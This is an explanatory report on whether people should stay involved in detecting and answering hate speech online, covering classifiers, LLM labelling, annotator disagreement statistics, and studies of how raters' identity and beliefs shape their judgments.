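# Human-AI collaboration in detecting and responding to hate speech: what the case for keeping people in the loop rests on

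## What is the argument for keeping people in the loop?

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Social media companies use software and human staff to search for it in users' posts, then decide what to do about the posts they find. Other users sometimes reply to such posts to argue with the author or support the people under attack. Software can now do some version of all this work, including replying. Many researchers still want people involved, often because people disagree about which posts are hateful.

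### Hate speech, offensive language and perceived hatefulness

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. International human rights law has no universal definition, and platforms write their own. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people based on listed protected characteristics, with exceptions that the UN definition lacks. For example, Meta generally bans insults about a protected group's mental health but permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, because they occur in political and religious debate. Such a post could fit the UN definition and stay up on Facebook.

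Some of Meta's rules depend on what the speaker meant. Users may repeat a slur to condemn it, or apply it to themselves in an empowering way, as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. Two people who read the policy carefully can therefore disagree about whether it allows the same post.

Software often confuses hate speech with offensive language, which is rude or aggressive but need not attack a protected group. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The researchers then ran the best available classifiers on the tweets. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, on average 38% were offensive but not hateful.

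Perceived hatefulness is how hateful a given reader judges a post to be. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (Ping, Hawdon and Rho, 2024) measured it on a scale from 1 ("a little") to 4 ("a great deal"). A reader may find a post deeply hateful and still concede that the platform's policy allows it. Evidence that readers disagree about how hateful a post is therefore doesn't necessarily show that they disagree about whether it breaks the rules the platform enforces.

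### How software turns a post into a decision

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples. Developers pay annotators, usually several to a post, to mark posts as hateful or not. They then combine the votes on each post into a single "gold label", most often by majority, and train the classifier to predict that label for new posts. The classifier outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the platform acts.

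A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can do the job without a training set of this kind. The operator gives it a post with a question or a written policy, and the model returns an answer. Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025), in *Tending to the Digital Commons*, distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question, from few-shot prompts, which add some labelled examples. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5.1 with zero-shot prompts and got one verdict per tweet, whereas the classifiers gave a score. Scores have the practical advantage of letting staff triage posts by reviewing the highest-ranking ones first.

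Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. High precision is hard to reach because hate speech is rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in every 100,000. A classifier that flagged 80% of those 290 and 1% of the other tweets would catch 232 hateful tweets and wrongly flag 997 others. Its recall would be 80%, but its precision only 19%. A higher threshold for flagging would avoid many of the 997 errors but miss more of the 290 hateful tweets. Calculating either measure requires someone to have already decided which tweets are hateful.

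A platform can remove a post it judges hateful, rank it lower in people's feeds or suspend the account. Counterspeech leaves the post up and replies to it directly, to discourage the author, support the targets or influence onlookers. The stakes of a wrong judgment depend on the response chosen, since a mistaken removal silences someone who could have answered a mistaken reply.

### Where a person can stand

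"Human in the loop" means that a person makes, checks or can overturn decisions that involve a model. The person can be involved at any point in the process.

| Place | What the person does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writer | Decides what counts as hate speech and which exceptions apply | Before any post comes in |
| Annotator | Labels the posts from which a model learns or against which developers test it | Before the model runs |
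| Reporting user | Alerts the platform to a post | After reading it |
| Reviewer | Confirms or rejects a model's verdict, or decides a case that the model leaves open | After a report or an automatic flag |
| Judge of appeals | Reconsiders a decision that somebody contests | After the decision |
| Author of a reply | Answers the post | While the post is up |
| Member of the targeted group | Brings the standpoint of the people under attack to any of these jobs | At any stage |

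Human involvement in moderation varies in reach and timing. A policy writer's choice affects every post on the platform, an annotator's label has a small influence on many posts, and a reviewer's ruling settles one. On timing, Lammerts (2022), in *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection*, contrasts proactive moderation, in which staff or algorithms search for hateful posts, with reactive moderation, which waits for reports from users who have already had to read the post.

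The share of moderation work that people do also varies enormously. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) states that Facebook made the vast majority of its moderation decisions with classifiers. X, by contrast, automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, according to its transparency report for 2024, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025). Both companies employed human moderators, so both could claim to have people in the loop.

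### The argument in four premises

Authors seldom spell the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs:

1. People disagree about which posts are hateful.
2. Their disagreement is not mere error.
3. A single automated verdict therefore imposes one view.
4. Involving people corrects this.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Ping and colleagues found low agreement among readers' ratings of hatefulness. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, even trained annotators working from Twitter's written policy agreed only moderately.

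Premise 2 is more contentious. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of human and LLM labels for hate speech on TikTok, describes a growing body of work that treats annotators' disagreement as signal rather than noise. On this view, a split vote carries information about how contested a post is, and a developer who discards the minority's votes loses that information. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that treating every annotator's view as valid suits a task such as sentiment analysis, but in hate speech detection it gives equal standing to every position on racism or sexism. If they are right, an annotator who sees nothing wrong with a racist post is mistaken, and overruling that annotator with a model loses no viewpoint worth keeping.

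Premise 3 rests on how developers build classifiers. According to Gordon and colleagues, classifiers usually reflect only the majority's opinion, for two reasons. Majority voting deletes the minority's labels before training starts. Even if the developer keeps every label, a model trained to minimize errors will do best by predicting the largest group's opinion. The loss of minority opinions affects some distinctions more than others. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of all annotator disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used dataset of labelled posts, is at the boundary between hateful and offensive. Many platform rules use that same boundary to decide whether to remove a post.

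A developer can avoid some of this by training a model to report the split, as in "60% of annotators would call this hateful". The platform must still remove the post or keep it, and either choice sides with one group of annotators, whether a model or a person decides. The problem with automated verdicts in premise 3 is therefore partly a problem with all verdicts, which makes the argument depend heavily on premise 4. The meaning of "corrects" in that premise depends on what a person is supposed to add, and the literature contains three different answers.

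### Knowledge, representation and answerability

The most common argument is that people have knowledge that models lack. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) want to combine the reliability of humans with the scale of machine learning by having people take over the cases in which the machine is unreliable. People are needed, according to *HateBuffer*, because whether a post is hate speech often depends on background about the group or person it targets. Bethencourt and colleagues add that models also handle sarcasm, coded language and deliberate misspelling badly.

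This knowledge version does not need premise 2. It assumes that a post has a right answer, which a better-informed judge would find, and that much disagreement comes from missing information. It is also an empirical claim, and it fails when the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked three people from outside Korea to judge whether 12 translated Korean comments were offensive. They got 22% right against the labels of native speakers, a score below chance partly because they could also answer "I don't know". They reached 61% when given notes on the cultural background, which an LLM had written after a web search. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 67% without the notes and 92% with them. Twelve comments and three people are too few to establish how large such gaps are in general, but the results make it hard to maintain that reviewers contribute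 context simply by being human when that context is Korean politics or a Korean comedy show.

Gordon and colleagues argue that the makers of a classifier should choose explicitly whose judgment it follows. They suggest giving women and Black people a central role in judging online toxicity because they are common targets of harassment. In their study, 18 moderators of online communities chose the make-up of a "jury" for a toxicity classifier. The moderators chose far more varied juries than the training data contained by default, with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors, and this changed the outcome for 14% of comments. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, also stresses the need to give a central role to the communities that hate speech harms. But it adds that members of the same community differ about when a slur is acceptable, so one gay reviewer cannot speak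 for all gay users.

Unlike the knowledge version, the representation version depends on premise 2, because a mistaken view has no obvious claim to be represented. But it does not strictly require a person to be involved when a post is judged. Gordon and colleagues' system uses simulated jurors. It predicts how each annotator in the dataset would have voted on a new comment, and nobody reads the comment before the verdict. If such predictions are good enough, a platform could represent a group by asking its members once, as annotators. A platform can also have a person review every case without representing any affected group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that companies often outsource review to low-paid workers at contractors, and nothing in that arrangement ensures that Muslims, for example, have any part in decisions about posts that attack them.

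The remaining argument is that a decision about what someone may say should come from a person who can give reasons for it and take the blame if it is wrong. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, in *The role of AI in Counterspeech*, argue that AI can support people in countering hate speech but cannot replace human responsibility. Bethencourt and colleagues call for pairing automated moderation with human judgment and transparent governance. Users seem to share this concern about responsibility to some extent. *Lost in Moderation* cites research in which people were more likely to question the accountability of an AI moderator when the content was ambiguous.

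Answerability would matter even if everyone agreed on what is hateful and the machine made fewer mistakes than the staff. It requires more than having a person approve the model's decisions. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each one, with no power to change the policy and no duty to explain, isn't answerable in any useful sense. Outsiders also have trouble telling what a platform's staff do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to be open about automation and human oversight, and Bluesky, a smaller social network, describes its moderation as a collaboration between humans and AI. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) had to infer what that meant from timing. It treats labels that appear at scale within seconds as probably automatic, and labels that take hours or days as signs of human involvement.

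The three versions of the argument require different reviewers. Suppose a classifier flags a gay user's post that contains a reclaimed slur. If people are needed for their knowledge, the platform needs someone who recognises the usage, whatever their own identity. If they are needed for representation, it needs several gay users, since they may disagree. If they are needed for answerability, it needs only an identifiable person who can reverse the decision and has to explain it, even if that person didn't already know the word.

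### The version for replies

The argument is different for counterspeech, because a reply imposes nothing. People who disagree about a post can each write their own reply, or none, without agreeing on a verdict. The case for human authors starts from the idea that a reply depends on how hateful the post seems and who the reader is.

Ping and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping people in the loop. They showed 458 adults in the United States three hateful posts each, drawn from a pool of 900, and asked them to write a reply to each. They also recorded whether the writer belonged to the group that the post attacked, which they call a topic-identity match. Writers with a match rated posts as more hateful, by a modest 0.18 points or so on a four-point scale. Writers who rated a post as more hateful tended to write longer and more positive replies. When the post concerned race or religion,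 writers with a match were also more confident in their reply's effect. By contrast, women who answered attacks on women found the writing harder and thought their replies less effective. These are correlations, and the writers judged effectiveness themselves. The study did not test whether any reply changed a hateful author's behaviour.

Ping and colleagues propose AI writing assistants, partly because people found empathetic replies the hardest to write. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) presents one such tool, CounterQuill, which teaches users about hate speech and then helps them draft a reply in their own voice. Other research bases the case for human involvement on the quality of the finished text. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), evaluators compared raw LLM drafts with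 versions that people had edited. They judged the edited reply better at following the guidelines in 68% of cases and the raw draft better in 31%. Obermaier and colleagues are more concerned that readers may see an AI-generated reply as impersonal or manipulative. An editor's skill, a target's experience and a reader's trust are separate reasons for having a human author, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

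### From "people disagree" to "add a person"

An example shows how far premise 1 is from premise 4. Suppose 60% of a platform's users would call a certain post hateful and 40% would not, and the platform picks reviewers at random from its users and has them judge independently. Two reviewers will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A single reviewer will side with the majority of users 60% of the time. A majority vote among three reviewers will match the majority of users about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648), rising to 73% with nine reviewers and 85% with 25. To reach 95%, the platform would need roughly 65 reviewers for this one post.

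A classifier that had learned the majority view perfectly would always give the majority's answer. Replacing it with a randomly chosen reviewer would produce the minority's answer in 40% of cases. Some people may welcome that as a rough kind of proportional representation, but it means that two users who post the same sentence can get opposite decisions, depending on which reviewer was on shift.

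The make-up of the panel can matter more than its size. Suppose a quarter of the users belong to the group that the post attacks, and 90% of them call it hateful, compared with 50% of everyone else. The overall figure is still 60%. But a panel of three from the targeted group will find the post hateful 97% of the time, while a panel of three from the other users will do so only 50% of the time.

Platforms usually respond to such splits by giving their reviewers more detailed instructions. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI for triage and people for the decision, with several independent reviews, targeted training and clear guidelines to reduce human error. That should make decisions more consistent, because reviewers judge whether a post breaks the rule rather than whether it is hateful. But this approach treats the split as error and leaves the contested judgment to whoever wrote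 the rule. The 40% who disagree have no more say than they had under the classifier. To give them a say, a platform would have to set the makeup of its panels in advance, as Gordon and colleagues do with their simulated juries, and defend that choice.

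## How much do people disagree about what is hateful?

Published measurements of agreement on hate speech range from slight to almost total. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one dataset with a score of 0.19 and another with 0.982, on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The posts and the questions differ between datasets, but the statistics can also mislead a reader who doesn't know how they work.

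### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of posts to which two annotators give the same label. When most posts are harmless, chance alone can make this percentage high. Two people who each label 95% of posts "not hateful" at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Krippendorff's alpha, a common correction, compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

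alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts. Each marks 20 as hateful, and 12 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 84% and they disagree on the other 16%. If each had picked 20 posts at random, they would be expected to disagree on 32% (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.32, or 0.50. The full formula also corrects for sample size, which barely changes the result here. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa, for larger groups, also adjust for the agreement expected by chance.

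The same raw agreement of 84% can give very different alphas, depending on how many posts the annotators mark:

| Posts each annotator marks as hateful | Posts both mark | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 12 | 84% | 32% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 84% | 18% | 0.11 |

As hateful labels become rarer, chance alone would produce less disagreement, so the same 16 disputed posts lower kappa more. In the last row, the annotators marked 18 posts as hateful between them and agreed on only two, so the low score seems fair if the aim is to find hateful posts. When a category is very rare, though, a single post can determine the score. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a project on posts from Myanmar, gives the example of a batch with one hateful post in 100. If one annotator spots it and the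 other doesn't, they agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0.0. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

Raw agreement percentages, by contrast, can hide disagreement about what is hateful. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which annotators labeled 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%, which means at least one annotator disagreed on roughly three-quarters of the tweets that the majority found hateful.

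### German tweets about refugees

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets from early 2016, during the European refugee crisis, by searching for hashtags that people can use as insults, such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. Six members of the team, all familiar with the definitions of hate speech in the literature, labeled 541 tweets, with two people labeling each one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

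The team then gave 20 of the tweets to 56 internet users. Twenty-five of the users saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone was asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

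The definition did change what people wanted Twitter to do. Without the definition, people called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. With it, both figures were 32.6%, and people answered the two questions differently in only 3.6% of cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. The definition's origin in a rule may also matter, since people who think a tweet breaks a rule will tend to want the platform to enforce it.

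Although individuals disagreed, the share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group closely tracked the share in the other, with a correlation of 0.895. This is compatible with a low alpha because alpha measures whether one annotator could stand in for another, while averaging over 25 or 31 people cancels out much of the variation between them. A platform that asked 25 people about every post could rank posts fairly consistently, but one that asked a single reviewer could not. The study is small, however, and the hashtags probably produced more borderline tweets than a random sample would have.

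Other projects have raised agreement by changing the task. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) compared two groups of annotators, 24 people in total. One group answered a single yes-or-no question based on the definition in Malta's criminal code. The other answered several smaller questions, such as whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat, and the researchers worked out the yes-or-no label from the answers. Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. In the Myanmar project, annotators labeled 100 posts a day for four days, initially in pairs who received the same posts. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round.

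Neither result shows that the annotators came to share a view of hate speech. In the Maltese study, the researchers took the last and most contestable step themselves, and the Myanmar figures are raw percentages. Experience in moderation doesn't guarantee agreement either. Gordon and colleagues cite research on moderators of a popular Reddit forum, who disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts and had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46.

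Recent figures, such as the moderate agreement in the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, are not much better. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a study of a related problem, annotators agreed on whether stigma was present for 66% of items. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to alpha that is less sensitive to rare categories. When a new annotator joined in the third round, raw agreement fell to 39%, mostly because the newcomer's labels differed from those of the other two, which shows how much one person can affect the result when there are so few annotators.

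### Strict and lenient annotators

A low alpha can mean that annotators differ at random or that they differ consistently. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They recruited 11,143 online workers in the United States to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Workers answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was disrespectful, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it was hate speech. The researchers combined the answers into one score per comment, on a continuous scale from supportive speech, through neutral remarks and hostility, to calls for genocide.

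Rasch measurement, the method they used, treats an annotator somewhat like an examiner who may mark harshly or generously. In simplified notation, the model is:

log(p(k) / p(k−1)) = θ − δ − s − τ

The left side compares the probabilities of two neighboring answers, such as "strongly agree" and "agree", where the higher answer always means more hateful. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about insults. τ captures how rarely people choose the higher of the two answers, and s is the annotator's "severity". The name is confusing because annotators with high severity have a higher threshold and call fewer comments hateful, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*.

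Suppose θ − δ − τ equals 1 for some comment and question. When choosing between the two answers, an annotator with a severity of 0 will pick the more hateful one 73% of the time, and an annotator with a severity of 2 only 27% of the time. They will often disagree, even though both apply their own standard consistently.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for both the comments' scores and the estimates of annotators' severity. The second figure means that most of the variation in estimated severity reflects lasting differences between annotators. Yet Sachdeva and colleagues found that alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was below 0.5 on all ten questions in the same dataset. Kennedy and colleagues see no contradiction. They argue that strict and lenient annotators should give different answers, so researchers should worry less about whether annotators agree and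 more about whether each one is consistent.

This works only as far as one number can describe an annotator's outlook. Without an extension, the model can't represent someone who is strict about insults to Muslims and lenient about insults to women. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the annotators, leaving 8,472, for reasons that included working too quickly and answering more erratically than the model predicts. Some of those people were surely careless, but others might have been classed as erratic for holding coherent but unusual views, because the model assumes that everyone ranks comments in roughly the same order.

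Some of the disagreement came from the answer options. Two people may agree that a comment is insulting and still differ over whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. When Sachdeva and colleagues merged the options, for example from five levels to two on the question about violence, alpha rose. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, likewise reports that finer rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels.

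### The same person, asked twice

People also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked online workers to label 50 items for each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed everything. On offensive language, they gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed in 68.3%. Abercrombie and two other researchers had earlier found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, on a hate speech task. Researchers seldom check for this. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 that reported whether annotators agreed with themselves.

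For offensive language, people disagreed with their own earlier answers on 25.6% of items and with each other on 31.7%. If everyone held the same underlying view but changed their answers at the measured rate, two people would still disagree on 25.6% of items. This inconsistency could therefore account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between people. The estimate is rough because it comes from 16 people and assumes that they are all equally inconsistent. The researchers also picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary posts.

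Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use such figures to explain why people disagree about an item. If people differ from each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. By this test, 18% of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30% ambiguous. But when two experts classified the items by hand, they agreed only weakly with each other on offensive language (kappa 0.26). Across the four tasks, their final classifications did not significantly match the pattern of agreement. The evidence that people contradict themselves is good, but using it to explain disagreement remains unproven.

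### Scoring a classifier against individuals

People's inconsistency makes classifiers harder to evaluate, because a classifier that contradicts someone's label may match the label that person would give on another day. Gordon and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution to address this, a year before their work on simulated juries. It estimates each person's "primary label", the one they would give most often if they judged the same post many times, and scores the classifier against those labels instead of the majority's.

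Their main test used a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 1.8 million comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. Toxicity overlaps with hate speech but also takes in abuse that targets no protected group. The dataset contained about 100,000 repeated labels, in which a person had judged the same comment more than once. The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate how often people waver.** If a person departs from their primary label with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments where 55–60% of annotators agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.
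2. **Remove the wavering from the split.** Take a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic. Some of the minority's votes are probably slips, as are some of the majority's. After the correction, the estimated split in stable opinions is about 65 to 35 instead of 60 to 40.
3. **Draw a new set of labels from the corrected split.** Gordon and colleagues drew ten per comment.
4. **Compare the classifier's verdict with each label.** If it calls this comment toxic, it is right for about 65% of people and wrong for the rest.

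They applied this to a model with a popular design from a public competition Jigsaw ran. The model had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure fell to 0.726 against individuals' primary labels. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision changed little, from 0.527 to 0.514.

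The model is long obsolete, but much of the fall had little to do with its quality. Gordon and colleagues also scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict. Its ROC AUC was 0.734, with a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.494. That recall means that about half of all stable judgments that a comment was toxic came from people the majority outvoted. A better model could have improved on the real one's precision, but any model that always gives the majority's verdict will contradict the people who were outvoted.

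The 0.734 applies only to a classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and one that ranked comments by the share of people who object could have a higher ROC AUC. Stanford HAI's news article about the research, *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), was therefore too definite when it put the real score of such models at "at most .73". The figure also depends on how wavering is estimated. Gordon and colleagues got 0.806 with a second method, which infers wavering from patterns across annotators. When they checked their main method on 577 comments that some people had labeled at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap between the ordinary ROC AUC and the one based on people's most frequent answers, so it may leave in some disagreement that is really noise.

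Still, wavering explains less of the disagreement here than in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. Two people disagree about a comment with a 60/40 split 48% of the time. If they shared a view and only wavered at the rate Gordon and colleagues measured, they would disagree 29% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and chose posts differently. The interval between labels may also differ, which matters because people become less consistent as more time passes. The share of disagreement that comes from stable opinion probably varies a good deal from one set of posts to another.

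For comparison, Gordon and colleagues ran the same procedure on two other tasks. A perfect majority classifier was still 99.7% accurate at identifying which sense of a word a sentence used, but only 62.6% accurate at judging whether articles were credible, so the problem isn't confined to abusive language.

### Which posts divide people

Annotators disagree most about comments in the middle of the scale. In the Rasch model, a lenient annotator picks the more hateful answer for the comment described earlier 27% of the time and a strict one 73%, a gap of 46 points. If the comment's hatefulness rises by four units, the figures become 95% and 99%. The annotators differ as much as before, but the comment is now far above both their thresholds.

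The data fit this picture reasonably well. Sachdeva and colleagues found that merging the answer options raised alpha especially sharply on the questions about violence and dehumanization. People seem to have agreed more on whether a comment was violent at all than on how violent it was. They also agreed relatively well on whom a comment was about, with alpha above 0.60 for every type of target except age, and highest for religion and disability. In the Jigsaw data, people departed from their primary label 12.2% of the time on average, but 17.6% of the time on comments that split people almost evenly, so individuals also tend to waver more on the posts that divide a group.

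*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives examples of posts that split people into opposing groups. One was a joke that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three annotators called it offensive, three called it not offensive, and none chose "maybe". Another tweet condemned men who use sexist names for their girlfriends. Two of five annotators marked it as offensive, possibly because it quoted the names. Meta has an exception for this kind of post, where users quote a slur to condemn it.

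An even split of this kind differs from general uncertainty, in which most people choose "maybe". To tell them apart, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here "low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of annotators who chose each part of the scale. The Trump joke scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum. A post scores 0 if everyone rates it "maybe" or if everyone calls it offensive.

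They then trained models to predict from the text alone how much annotators would disagree. For hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about 0.45 at best, on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with about 11 annotators each. It was 0.39 for offensive language and 0.31 for toxicity. The wording of a post therefore partly predicts how much people will disagree about it. But the models often underestimated the opposition index where it was high, so a platform that used them to choose posts for extra review would tend to miss some of the most divisive ones.

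## Who disagrees with whom?

Some annotators are consistently stricter than others. In surveys, people tend to judge a post more harshly when it attacks their own group, but the effect is usually small, and people's beliefs can predict their judgments better than their identity does.

### Readers whose own group is under attack

Ping and colleagues surveyed 458 US adults, using 170 to 183 hateful posts on each of five topics: race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and disability. Participants rated how hateful a post was only if they had first said it was hateful, so the ratings may miss disagreement about whether a post is hateful at all. After discarding poor replies, the researchers had 1,261 post-reply pairs.

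They analyzed these with a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that the same person rated several posts. It gives every person and every post a separate baseline, then estimates what a topic-identity match adds. In simplified form:

rating = average + person + post + 0.181 × match + other traits + error

"Match" is 1 if the reader belongs to the group under attack and 0 otherwise, so the estimated effect of a match is 6% of the range of the four-point scale. In a simpler version of the model without traits, differences between people accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings and differences between posts for 19%. The rest, more than half, came from chance and from how particular people reacted to particular posts.

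The abstract links the effect of a match to race and sexual orientation, but the results section gives only one estimate for all five topics. It separately reports that readers in general found posts on race and sexual orientation more hateful. That finding is uncertain too, because race and disability stand out instead in a later model that adds features of the replies. It is also puzzling that writers matched the target in 202 of 264 replies about sexual orientation and 173 of 255 about disability, far more than one would expect from a general sample of US adults. The study is decent evidence for a small average effect, but weak evidence about which topics it applies to.

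The match made more difference when the same people rated their own replies on five-point scales. Writers with a match were more satisfied with their replies about race (by 0.26 points) and disability (0.31). They also rated their replies about race (0.42) and religion (0.37) as more effective. According to the abstract, a match also generally made replies easier to write. For race and religion, however, the reduction in difficulty was close to zero.

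The pattern was reversed for gender. Writers with a match rated their replies 0.68 points less effective and found them 0.39 points harder to write, mainly because of the women in the sample. Ping and colleagues suggest two explanations, which the survey did not test. Women may find it harder to confront men as a group because they have close relationships with many of them, or they may fear confirming stereotypes about how women argue.

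Confidence in a reply also depended heavily on the writer. Differences between people accounted for 68% of the variation in perceived effectiveness, and people who commented often or used their real names online were more confident. The kind of reply mattered less, with writers 0.13 to 0.19 points more satisfied with empathetic replies than with jokes, warnings or rebuttals. Writers who found a post more hateful were less likely to answer it with a rebuttal. People who had used ChatGPT before the study reported slightly less difficulty.

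### Experience, religion and age

In a much larger survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) studied how readily people object to comments in general. They had 17,280 people in the United States rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a flag, then estimated how each trait changed the odds of flagging a random comment, holding the other traits constant.

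Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column below converts the results into percentages, assuming the comparison person flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
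| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Women and men did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. The two strongest predictors were religion and LGBTQ+ identity, which don't describe a single social group. Religious participants were especially likely to object to profanity and threats, so two people could flag the same comment for different reasons. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories only 0.4% of the time.

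Because the comments were random, most had nothing to do with the rater's own identity. The table shows how readily people object in general, whereas Ping and colleagues measured how people react to attacks on their own group. Kumar and colleagues also asked about toxicity, which is broader than hate speech, and deliberately included many borderline comments. The percentages would probably differ on an ordinary feed.

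The two surveys have conflicting results on exposure to hate. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had seen others being targeted flagged fewer comments, possibly because they had become desensitized. Ping and colleagues found that people who more often encountered online hate gave higher ratings. Neither result shows how exposure affects a person, because someone who readily finds posts hateful will also report seeing more hate. Kumar and colleagues also asked about past experiences only after the rating task, which may have influenced the answers.

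### Beliefs about racism and free speech

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured beliefs directly. In the first of two studies, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of "racist beliefs" that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment toward minorities.

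People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. So did people who thought offensive speech should be free from restriction (−0.47) and conservatives (−0.44). People who thought hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist (0.53).

Race made less difference than racist beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings (the square of the correlation between them). On the same scale, race accounts for about 1%, and would account for about 2% if the sample had contained equal numbers of Black and white people.

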